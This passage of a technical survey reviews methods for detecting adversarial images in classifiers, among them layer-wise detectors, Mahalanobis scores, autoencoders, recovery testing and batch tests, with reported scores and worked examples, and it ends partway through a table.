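The deepest detector outperformed every other single detector against every attack, unlike in the earlier study. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because each detector copies the part of the classifier beyond its attachment point, which makes the shallowest detector the largest and perhaps the hardest to train. The FGSM and PGD attacks could also change each pixel by up to 51 brightness steps, more than six times the usual limit of 8.

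The reported false-positive rates for CIFAR-10 are at most 0.06%. Sivamani and colleagues write that when they tested detectors in pairs, both had to flag an image. Under that rule, a pair can't catch more than either detector alone, yet the shallowest and deepest together caught 96.5% of FGSM images and the shallowest alone caught only 89.0%. Probably a flag from either was enough. The researchers trained the detectors on the same attack they tested them on, and left unseen attacks to future work.

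*DLA*, short for dense-layer analysis, also combines several layers. Dense layers are those in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before, and many classifiers end with one or more of them. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, joined the activations of all a classifier's dense layers into one long list and trained a second network, the alarm model, to classify the list as clean or adversarial. They report the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are real) with the detection rate $R$:

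$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On handwritten digits, alarm models tested on the attack they were trained on had F1 scores between 0.975 and 0.993. On CIFAR-10, their scores ranged from 0.727 to 0.855. The low end is poor, since flagging every image in an even mix of clean and adversarial images gives 0.67. On average, the CIFAR-10 alarm models wrongly flagged 22% of clean images and missed 16% of adversarial ones. CW was the hardest attack to detect. On its CIFAR-10 images, the alarm models for all the attacks averaged an F1 of only about 0.50, so Sperl and colleagues' hope that the method will "most likely" catch future attacks looks optimistic.

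A high detection rate against fixed attacks was a poor guide to how much an attacker had to change an input to evade the detector. In the detector-aware test on digits, where detection had been nearly perfect, a CW attack on both the protected network and the detector still succeeded 99% of the time, with changes only 62% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84% of the time, but the average L2 change rose from 0.14 to 5.06, ten times the RobustBench budget.

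*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that an adversarial image's features drift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one as they pass through the layers. This could explain why depth mattered in the results of Metzen and colleagues. An attack such as BIM keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so by the last layers the features of an adversarial cat image may look much like those of an ordinary dog image, and the signs of tampering would be clearer in the middle layers. DeepFool stops just across the decision boundary, which leaves the last layers with features that belong to neither class. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and it fits the observer networks less well, since the deepest observer also did best against PGD.

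A detector that reads more of the network does not necessarily perform better. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared the features of the last hidden layer with a "knowledge matrix", a much fuller description of how the network processes an input. With detectors fitted only to clean data, the last-layer features gave better detection on all 16 attacks tried, with an average AUC of 0.918 against 0.798 for the knowledge matrix. For now, the layer is best chosen by experiment for each network, preferably against more than one attack.

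### Is the class boundary tilted?

Metzen and colleagues took an explanation for their detector's success from *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). Realistic images make up a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values. Researchers often picture them as a thin, curved sheet, called the data manifold, in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Training teaches a classifier to separate the classes on the sheet but does little to control where the class boundary lies elsewhere. The boundary can tilt until it is close to the sheet and almost parallel to it, so that a very small step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

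A small example shows how. Suppose an image has only two measurements. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second, $x_2$, hardly varies and always lies between −0.01 and 0.01. Both of these scores classify every clean image correctly, with positive meaning "dog":

$$\text{upright: } x_1 \qquad\qquad \text{tilted: } x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

A dog at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the upright boundary but only $1/\sqrt{1^2+10^2} \approx 0.10$ from the tilted one. The shortest path to the tilted boundary changes $x_1$ by about −0.01 and $x_2$ by about −0.10, which takes $x_2$ ten times further from zero than in any clean image. A detector that flags every image with $x_2$ outside its normal range would catch this attack. To fool both the classifier and the detector, the attacker would have to move $x_2$ no further than −0.01 and reduce $x_1$ by 0.9, which would nearly turn the dog into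 a cat.

In this example, a simple detector almost repairs the classifier, even against an informed attacker. However, a small adjustment to the attack brought the detector of Metzen and colleagues close to chance. If the tilting account is right, their detector had presumably learned only some of the directions off the sheet.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial images leave the sheet. They used letters generated from known fonts, rotations and distortions, so they knew exactly what the sheet was. For each adversarial letter, the nearest point on the sheet was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had moved the image off the sheet nearly at right angles. A cruder test on real handwritten characters gave the same result.

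This is weaker support than it may seem, because random noise would do much the same. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary locally in only 9 to 32 of their 3,072 dimensions, depending on the method. Even with 32 dimensions, a step in a random direction would have only about a tenth of its length along the sheet. The tilting account adds that attacks leave the sheet in particular directions, towards a nearby class boundary, and that a detector can learn to recognise these directions.

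Two experiments by Sperl and colleagues fit this account, though other accounts might predict the same results. In the first, they mixed in clean images with as much added noise as the adversarial ones. The F1 score for FGSM on a CIFAR-10 ResNet fell only from 0.815 to 0.791, so the alarm model was not just reacting to noise. In the second, they trained an alarm model to recognise clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and it failed, presumably because ordinary mistakes happen on the sheet, where there is no unusual direction to detect.

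Haldar and colleagues also prove, for two-layer networks and data in well-separated clusters, that smaller off-sheet changes can fool the network when the gap between the dimension of the data and the number of pixels is larger. They attribute this to the part of each unit's weights that points off the sheet. On clean data, this part adds little more than a constant, so training does not remove it, but an attacker can exploit it.

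Their conclusion that needlessly high resolution makes a network more vulnerable is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Tanay and Griffin. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, it still took about the same change per pixel to make a linear classifier misclassify them. The two may disagree because the theorem assumes that each cluster has its own small random offset in the directions that otherwise carry no information, and enlarging a digit adds no such offset.

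In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the class boundary nearest to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. On an ordinarily trained network, the boundary was still so close after fifty perpendicular directions that the image changes needed to reach it were hard to see. It also mostly stayed close in between these directions. This counts against the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial images sit in rare, isolated pockets, and it fits a boundary that runs alongside the data. Paiton and colleagues did not test Tanay and Griffin's proposal that overfitting causes this.

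Having fifty directions makes detection harder, though, because an attacker can vary which ones they use. Metzen and colleagues point out that their detector can generalise only if attacks choose among the possible changes consistently, as the attacks they tested evidently did.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a different explanation. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images for a single class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of that class. If every class fills nearly the whole space, any image is close to every class, whether or not a boundary is tilted. Across 18 networks, those with smaller class regions were more robust, as this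 account predicts. The two explanations may be compatible, since in both, classifiers confidently label regions that contain no natural images. But a detector that follows one or two tilted directions would be of little use if nearly all directions are available.

Some adversarial images may stay on the sheet. Stutz and colleagues made such images by adjusting the settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation, instead of its pixels. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images, and the changes were larger and more meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8. A detector trained to recognise departures from the sheet would have no basis for flagging them.

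*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that the attacks that still succeed stay closer to the sheet. If so, those attacks should be harder to detect, which is a problem for combining adversarial training with a detector. Sivamani and colleagues also expect adversarial training to make detection harder, but because it makes the hidden representations of clean and attacked images more alike. They did not test this.

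### When the protected network is replaced

When an operator upgrades the protected network, the new layers may have different sizes, and even if the sizes match, the same value can represent something different. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried to transfer a detector between networks after such a change in *GraphRectify*, published in October 2026.

Their detector starts from four stages of the old network. At each stage, it averages the features over the whole image, and a small projection layer turns the result into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. The detector then links the four nodes into a graph. The weight of the link from node $i$ to node $j$ depends on the cosine similarity of their lists:

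$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, \cos(v_i, v_j)) + [i=j]}{\sum_n \big(\max(0, \cos(v_i, v_n)) + [i=n]\big)}.$$

The term $[i=j]$ is 1 when the two nodes are the same and 0 otherwise. If a node has similarities of 0.5, 0 and −0.2 with the other three, the numerators are 2 for itself and 0.5, 0 and 0 for the others, so the weights are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The graph module updates each node twice, each time using these weights to mix in the others. A final small network, the readout, then estimates the probability that the image is adversarial from the updated nodes, the weights and a measure of how much linked nodes disagree. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained all of this on clean images and PGD copies, with the old classifier frozen.

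When a new classifier arrives, they keep the graph module and the readout exactly as they are. They train only new projection layers and a set of small correction networks $R_i$, which adjust each node of the new network using the matching node of the old one:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\big).$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no number in a node can change by more than 0.1, so the result still depends mainly on the new network's own features. The method requires extra computation because the old classifier must also process every image.

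Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three replacements. They swapped an 18-layer ResNet for a 34-layer one, did the reverse, and swapped the 18-layer ResNet for MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different design. Every attack was detector-aware, with a budget of 8/255. *GraphRectify* averaged an AUC of 0.877 across the tests, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The gain was largest for MobileNetV2, at 0.850 compared with 0.781. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was less impressive, at 71% compared with 67%.

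The advantage depended on how much training data was available for the new network. The table shows the AUC of a fresh detector, followed by that of the transferred one. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of objects and animals, with far fewer labels:

| Share of data | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 / 0.826 | 0.727 / 0.564 | 0.771 / 0.903 |
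| 5% | 0.910 / 0.933 | 0.802 / 0.758 | 0.838 / 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 / 0.943 | 0.821 / 0.819 | 0.830 / 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 / 0.942 | 0.824 / 0.869 | 0.834 / 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888 / 0.932 | 0.840 / 0.870 | 0.821 / 0.954 |

With 1% of the data (about 420 images for CIFAR-10), the fresh detector did better on average, scoring 0.789 to the transferred detector's 0.764. This is unfortunate, because an operator with very little data has the most to gain from reusing an old detector. SVHN was the exception, with the transferred detector well ahead.

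The fresh detectors may also have trailed partly because they had too little training. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, each received at most 100 updates, while the transferred one built on a graph module that had already received up to 200. This explanation is weaker on SVHN, where the fresh detectors received up to 600 updates and still trailed by the widest margin.

*GraphRectify* lost its advantage when Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the old classifier's nodes with zeros. The average AUC fell to 0.819, below that of a fresh detector, and removing the correction networks had the same effect. So the old detector's frozen graph module was of little use by itself. The gain seems to come from running a second classifier on the same image, which makes the method partly a comparison between two models.

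Without further training, the old graph module and readout had an AUC of 0.299 on the new network, far below chance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute this to the mismatch between the two networks' features. The attacks probably also contributed, because they were designed to lower the detector's score. If a detector responds to nothing useful, such an attack can push the scores of adversarial images below those of clean ones. If so, reversing the scores would not fix the detector, because an attacker who knew about the reversal would push them the other way.

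The same attacks raise a doubt about the main result. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the old network's nodes as "detached", which means that gradients do not flow back through them. This is sensible during training, but they do not mention restoring gradient flow for the attacks. If it stayed blocked, the attacker could not work out how changing a pixel would alter the old network's contribution, which is the part of the detector that improved its performance. An attack using gradients through both networks could then bring the AUC below 0.877.

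## Can a detector be built from clean data only?

A detector trained on one attack can do worse than chance on another. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tuned an older detector on FGSM images and tested it on BIM images made against the same CIFAR-10 network. Its AUC was 0.03, meaning it rated almost every attacked image as more normal than the clean ones. When they tuned it on BIM images instead, its AUC was 0.97. The detector's measurements could clearly separate BIM images from clean ones, but tuning on FGSM had combined them in a way that reversed the ranking.

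A detector can instead model how clean inputs normally behave inside the protected network and flag inputs that depart from that behaviour. Such a detector needs no list of attacks, but it will also flag harmless inputs that are unusual. It takes some checking to tell whether a method uses only clean data, because its designers may have used attacked images to fit the model of normal behaviour, to tune or combine its scores, or to choose a threshold.

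### Distance from the nearest class

Lee and colleagues start from $f(x)$, the hidden representation just before the logits. They assume that the representations of each class $c$ form a bell-shaped cloud, a multivariate Gaussian, with its own centre $\mu_c$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely each measurement varies within a class and which measurements vary together. The density of class $c$ is then

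$$p(f \mid c) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)\big).$$

The reason for this assumption is that it leads to the kind of classifier the network already has. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid f) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top f + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top f + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12 \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \ln \pi_c.$$

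This is a layer of logits followed by softmax. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. Their evidence is that assigning each image to the nearest class centre, with distance measured using $\Sigma^{-1}$, was about as accurate as the original softmax classifier.

To fit the model, they need only clean training images and their labels. With $N_c$ images in class $c$ and $N$ in total, the estimates are

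$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1N \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance from class $c$, and the resulting score, are

$$D_c^2(x) = \big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big), \qquad M(x) = -\min_c D_c^2(x).$$

A low $M$ means that the input is far from every class.

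Suppose $f$ has just two measurements. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (4, 4). Within each class, both measurements have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together:

$$\hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An image that differs from a class centre by $(a, b)$ therefore has $D^2 = (a^2 - 1.6ab + b^2)/0.36$. Two images with equally common classes give:

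| Representation | $D^2$ from cats | $D^2$ from dogs | Score $M$ | Softmax probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.1 | 10.0 | −1.1 | 98.8% |
| (1, −1) | 10.0 | 27.8 | −10.0 | 99.99% |

Both images are a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the centre of the cat images. But cats rarely have one measurement above average and the other below, so the image at (1, −1) is much more unusual. If the features were Gaussian, and distance accounted for how the two measurements vary together, 57% of clean cat images would lie further out than (1, 1), and only 0.7% further out than (1, −1).

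Softmax gives the more unusual image higher confidence. It only compares the classes with one another, so it cancels out the part of the distance that all classes share, which shows whether the image resembles any of them.

### Where attack examples come back in

The full method uses several layers. At the end of each block of the network, Lee and colleagues average each feature over the image, then fit class centres and a covariance matrix to these averages. Before computing a layer's score, they shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. This is FGSM in reverse, and in their experiments it helped separate normal images from foreign ones, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$.

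Lee and colleagues fitted the weights $\alpha_\ell$ with a logistic regression on clean and attacked images from a tenth of the test set. They tuned the size of the pixel shift on the same images. So their detector needed attacked images, although its model of normal behaviour uses clean data only.

They also tuned the detector on FGSM alone and tested it on other attacks. These are the AUCs for a 34-layer ResNet:

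| Test attack | CIFAR-10, tuned on the test attack | CIFAR-10, tuned on FGSM | SVHN, tuned on the test attack | SVHN, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.954 |
| CW | 0.958 | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.867 |
| DeepFool | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.957 | 0.722 |

For tuning the detector, FGSM was a good substitute for BIM, a fair one for CW, and a poor one for DeepFool. On a second network, DenseNet, the choice of tuning attack made almost no difference for CIFAR-10. No score fell anywhere near the older detector's 0.03, which suggests that a model built from clean data limits the drop in performance when the detector is tuned on the wrong attack.

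The paper's introduction describes the 95.8% for CW as the share of attacked images caught at a 5% false-positive rate, but its results give the same number as an AUC. It is more likely an AUC, which would be a weaker result. If the scores for clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.958 would mean catching about 79% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. All these attacks were fixed, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far later attacked a Mahalanobis detector directly in their 2026 verifier study.

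### Autoencoders between the layers

A Gaussian cloud describes a curved data manifold only crudely. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) replaced it with autoencoders in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*. An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that list. An autoencoder trained on clean data rebuilds typical inputs well but unfamiliar ones badly.

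Wójcik and colleagues trained one autoencoder at the end of each block of a frozen classifier. They used each autoencoder's reconstruction error, which estimates how far a representation lies from the manifold, and the length of its latent vector, which measures how typical the representation's position along the manifold is. The reconstruction error was more useful, which fits the view that attacks mainly push images off the manifold. The normal class included images with random noise, which made the test harder.

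A final classifier turns these measurements into a verdict, and here the method splits into two versions. One is a support vector machine trained on clean and attacked images. The other is an Isolation Forest, which Wójcik and colleagues fitted to clean images alone. It splits the data at random values again and again, and treats a point as abnormal if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs were:

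| Attack | ResNet, with attack examples | ResNet, clean only | DenseNet, with attack examples | DenseNet, clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| BIM | 0.996 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| PGD | 0.974 | 0.773 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| CW | 0.950 | 0.743 | 0.978 | 0.682 |
| DeepFool | 0.864 | 0.782 | 0.914 | 0.653 |

Most of the difference seems to come from the attack examples. The support vector machine also received the whole latent vectors, but when Wójcik and colleagues restricted it to the two measurements per layer, its average AUC fell by only 0.01.

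Attacked images help a designer choose which layers to rely on. For DeepFool, Wójcik and colleagues found the last blocks most informative, while Lee and colleagues often got better results from earlier layers than from the final one. FGSM was already easy to detect after the first block. A designer who has attacked images can train a classifier to weight the layers, but one who has only clean images has no direct way to tell a layer that reveals attacks from one that merely varies a lot.

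### Pulling the classes apart first

*U-CAN* addresses a different weakness. The hidden layers of an ordinary classifier are not designed for detection, and their features often mix the classes together until late in the network, so an attacked image does not stand out. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) froze the classifier and attached a small auxiliary network to each of 12 to 16 of its layers, depending on the architecture.

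Each auxiliary network combines the layer's channels, averages the result over the image and scales it to length 1, so that every image becomes a point on a sphere. It also learns a centre for each class on that sphere. Training uses ArcFace, a loss function from face recognition. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between an image and the centre of class $j$, and $y$ is the correct class, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

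where $s$ is a fixed scale and $m$ is a handicap. With a handicap of 30°, an image 40° from its own centre counts as if it were 70° away, and its cosine falls from 0.77 to 0.34. To keep the loss low, training must pull images well inside their own class and push the centres apart. Mizrahi and colleagues used only clean images for this.

The auxiliary networks supply better features to an existing detector, such as deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN), which then determines whether an image is adversarial. DKNN stores the hidden representations of clean images and, for each new input, finds the stored images closest to it at every layer. If the network predicts "dog" but many of the neighbours are cats, the prediction is suspect. DKNN measures the same kind of mismatch for a separate set of clean images. If only 2% of them have a mismatch at least as large as the input's, the input gets a credibility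 of 0.02.

Where classes overlap, even clean images have mixed neighbours, so disagreement says little. Refined features should make it rarer among clean images and therefore more telling. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this with DKNN and with Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), which combines support vector machines at several layers. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three datasets and three classifiers, at a budget of 8/255:

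| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKNN | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.807 | 0.787 |
| DKNN with U-CAN | 0.769 | 0.917 | 0.866 | 0.836 |
| DNR | 0.689 | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DNR with U-CAN | 0.797 | 0.951 | 0.883 | 0.858 |

U-CAN's refined features helped DNR where it had done poorly but not where it already did well, a difference the averages hide. With a vision transformer on six ImageNet classes, U-CAN raised DNR's F1 score against AutoAttack from 0.664, which is no better than flagging every image when half are adversarial, to 0.954. With a ResNet-50 on the same images, it lowered the score from 0.994 to 0.926.

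The scores in the table are also favorable to every detector. For each attack, classifier and dataset, Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 score, which requires knowing which images were attacked. An operator with only clean data would have to set the threshold another way and would do at best equally well. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

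### Sudden jumps between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, kept to clean data at all three stages. Their hypothesis is that an adversarial change does not grow steadily through the network but jumps at one or a few layers. Let $d_k$ be the squared difference between the clean and altered image's representations at layer $k$, divided by the number of values there. The growth at each step is

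$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

If the differences at five successive layers are 1, 1.2, 1.3, 13 and 15, the growth factors from one layer to the next are about 1.2, 1.1, 10 and 1.2, and the factor of 10 makes up 74% of their sum. Yun and colleagues measured these factors for harmless changes, such as cropping, flipping and random noise, and set an upper limit for each layer. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded at least one limit, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. The largest factor made up 70% of the sum on average.

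In deployment, the detector has no clean original to compare with, so it can't compute $A_k$. Recovery Testing gets round this by training small networks on clean images to reconstruct each intermediate layer from the last one. If an attack disturbs a middle layer in a way that the last layer does not normally go with, the reconstruction fails there. With $e_k$ as the squared reconstruction error at each of $n$ layers, the score is

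$$\mathrm{RT} = \big(\ln n - H(q)\big)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1n\sum_k e_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{e_k}}{\sum_j e^{e_j}},$$

where $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$ is the entropy, which is highest when the errors are all equal. Errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average but give 0.78, because most of the error falls on one layer.

There is no later layer from which to reconstruct the logits, so Yun and colleagues added Logit-layer Testing. It applies up to six mild image transformations, which training on clean images has adjusted so that they alter the hidden layers but leave the prediction steady. For each transformation $g$, the test measures the change in the output, $\Delta_g^{\text{out}}$, and in the hidden layers, $\Delta_g^{\text{hid}}$. Leaving out small constants that keep the logarithm finite, the score over $G$ transformations is

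$$\mathrm{LT} = \frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G} \ln \frac{H(p(x))\,\Delta_g^{\text{out}}}{\Delta_g^{\text{hid}}}.$$

The entropy $H(p(x))$ of the class probabilities gives more weight to inputs for which the network spreads probability across several classes. A high score means the prediction is unstable relative to the amount of internal change.

The detector combines the two tests by ranking each score against those of clean images, converting each rank to a position on a standard bell curve, and adding the squares of the two positions. A median score contributes 0, and a score at the 97.5th percentile contributes about 3.8. Because the positions are squared, an unusually low score also counts as suspicious.

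Yun and colleagues set the threshold from clean images, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did for their verifier. On average, this keeps the false-positive rate at or below its target as long as future clean inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. In one check, the rate was 5.6% against a target of 5%. When later clean images differed from the originals, the old threshold flagged too many of them, and recalibrating on new ones brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

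Against fixed attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the combined detector had AUCs of 0.9985 for FGSM, 0.9999 for AutoAttack and 0.960 for Square. With these AUCs, at a 5% false-positive rate, it must catch at least 97% of the FGSM images and 99% of the AutoAttack images. The guaranteed minimum for Square is only about 20%, though the true rate is probably much higher. On ImageNet, the combined detector's AUC for CW was 0.912, lower than that of either test alone.

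The detector performs much worse against detector-aware attacks. Yun and colleagues aimed their attack at the combined score and supplied gradients for steps that would normally block them. With a budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on all but 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had originally got right. Raising the false-positive rate to 25% increased the share of failed attacks to between 44% and 54%.

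This happened even though the two goals conflicted. For 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD images, the pixel changes that would increase the classifier's error pointed away from those that would lower the Recovery score. An attacker must compromise between the goals, but a budget of 8/255 was usually large enough to achieve both. The attack also improved as it put more weight on evading the detector, up to the largest weight Yun and colleagues tried, so a larger weight might work even better. With a smaller budget of 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps, a different detector-aware attack failed on 75% of images at the same false-positive rate.

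Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised the failure rate of the 8/255 attack to 93%. This is surprising, given the earlier conjectures that adversarial training makes the remaining attacks harder to detect. Each defence may block attacks that the other misses. But the attack was designed for the detector alone, and the improvement is large enough that the pair is worth testing against stronger attacks before anyone relies on it.

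### Varying the weights instead of reading the layers

All the methods so far look for unusual hidden representations, which an attacker can try to make look normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead ask whether a small set of trusted inputs can account for the network's behaviour on a new one. They make many copies of the network, each with small random changes to its weights that keep it accurate on clean data. For each copy they record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, using the original network's prediction as the label.

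Suppose four copies of the network have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted photograph of a dog. If their losses on a new photograph are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the two sets of losses have a correlation of 1, which suggests that the network relies on the same weights for both photographs. If the new losses are instead 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation is 0. The detector averages these correlations over all the trusted inputs, or over those of the best-matching class, and flags a new input if the average is low.

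Keenan and colleagues developed the method mainly for backdoors, where somebody has trained a network to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears. They call their evidence on adversarial images preliminary. They ran clean images and PGD images with a budget of 8/255 through a CIFAR-10 network and drew a map that placed inputs with similar loss patterns close together. Within each class, the clean and adversarial images formed separate groups. This shows that the network handles them differently, but making the map requires all the test images at once, and a detector that screens inputs one by one doesn't have them all.

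Their theoretical argument also applies imperfectly to adversarial images. A backdoor must not reduce the network's accuracy on clean data, so it should depend on weights that matter little for clean predictions. An adversarial image exploits whatever the network learned in ordinary training, which may overlap with what the network uses to classify clean images. The method is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 altered copies, or 0.015 seconds with 250.

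### Testing a batch instead of an input

When a single input gives only faint evidence, a detector can pool evidence from several. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones, as Grosse and colleagues did with MMD. Zhou, Tian and colleagues argue that MMD responds mainly to shifts in the average representation, while attacks often change how widely the representations spread. They measure this change in spread in two ways.

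Variance discrepancy compares the overall spread of the two sets. For a set $Z$ and a similarity function $\ell$ that is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones, the spread is

$$\hat V(Z) = 1 - \text{average of } \ell(f(z), f(z')) \text{ over all pairs } z \ne z' \text{ in } Z,$$

and the discrepancy is $(\hat V(X) - \hat V(Y))^2$. If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.7 and pairs in the batch average 0.6, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.4 and the discrepancy is 0.01.

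Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy measures each image's stability by adding random noise to the image several times and recording how its representation varies. It then compares these patterns of variation between the batch and the clean set. USAD combines both measures, accounting for their correlation on clean data.

To set the threshold, USAD repeatedly pools the clean set and the batch, splits the pool at random into two new sets and recomputes the combined measure. If the batch is clean, the value for the real split should be similar to the values for the random splits. USAD raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the random ones, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches. The power of the test is the share of adversarial batches that trigger an alarm.

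On CIFAR-10, with PGD at 4/255, USAD had a power of 1.000 for batches of ten adversarial images, compared with 0.292 for an MMD-based test. Under a detector-aware version of PGD, its power was 0.818 with ten images and 0.998 with twenty. The power of variance discrepancy alone dropped from 1.000 to 0.186 with ten images when the attack targeted it, so USAD's good result depends on the combination.

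The batch test checks whether a group of inputs, taken together, comes from the same source as clean data, so a power of 0.818 does not mean that it detects 81.8% of adversarial inputs. A group can be much easier to judge than a single input. Suppose adversarial inputs score half a standard deviation higher than clean ones on some measurement. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector that judges inputs one at a time catches only 13% of the adversarial ones. Averaging the scores of ten adversarial inputs gives a power of 47%, and averaging fifty gives 97%, because the random variation cancels out while the shift remains.

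The calculation assumes that every input in the batch is adversarial. If only ten of the fifty are, the power falls to about 17%, and with one in fifty it is barely above the false-alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect in batches of fifty, where USAD's power was 0.900 when 60% of the images were clean and 0.350 when 80% were. Variance discrepancy alone still had a power of 0.778 when 80% were clean. The test therefore suits attacks that require many attempts, because an attacker who needs only one success, such as a single forged face scan, can hide it among ordinary inputs or send it alone.

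A new camera or a change of season can also alter the inputs and set off an alarm. The alarm applies to the whole batch, so rejecting the batch would reject clean inputs along with adversarial ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the alarm to slow down a suspicious source or to start a check of each input that takes more computation. They also show how to split the combined measure into contributions from individual images, which helps decide which images to examine first, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the batch.

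## How much can be read from the network's final scores?

A CIFAR-10 classifier produces only ten logits but many thousands of hidden activations, so a detector that reads just the logits can be very small. However, attacks are designed to control these logits.

### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector of this kind needs no training. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), to catch ordinary mistakes and inputs unlike the training data. It takes the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, and flags inputs for which this is low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with the energy score:

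$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{Z_k}.$$

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly the negative of that logit. Training lowers the energy of typical inputs, so an input with high energy is suspicious.

Suppose a network labels three images "cat". One is a clean photograph of a cat, and the other two are attacked photographs of trucks:

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Truck logit | Top probability | Energy |
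|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 10 | 7 | 1 | 95.2% | −10.05 |
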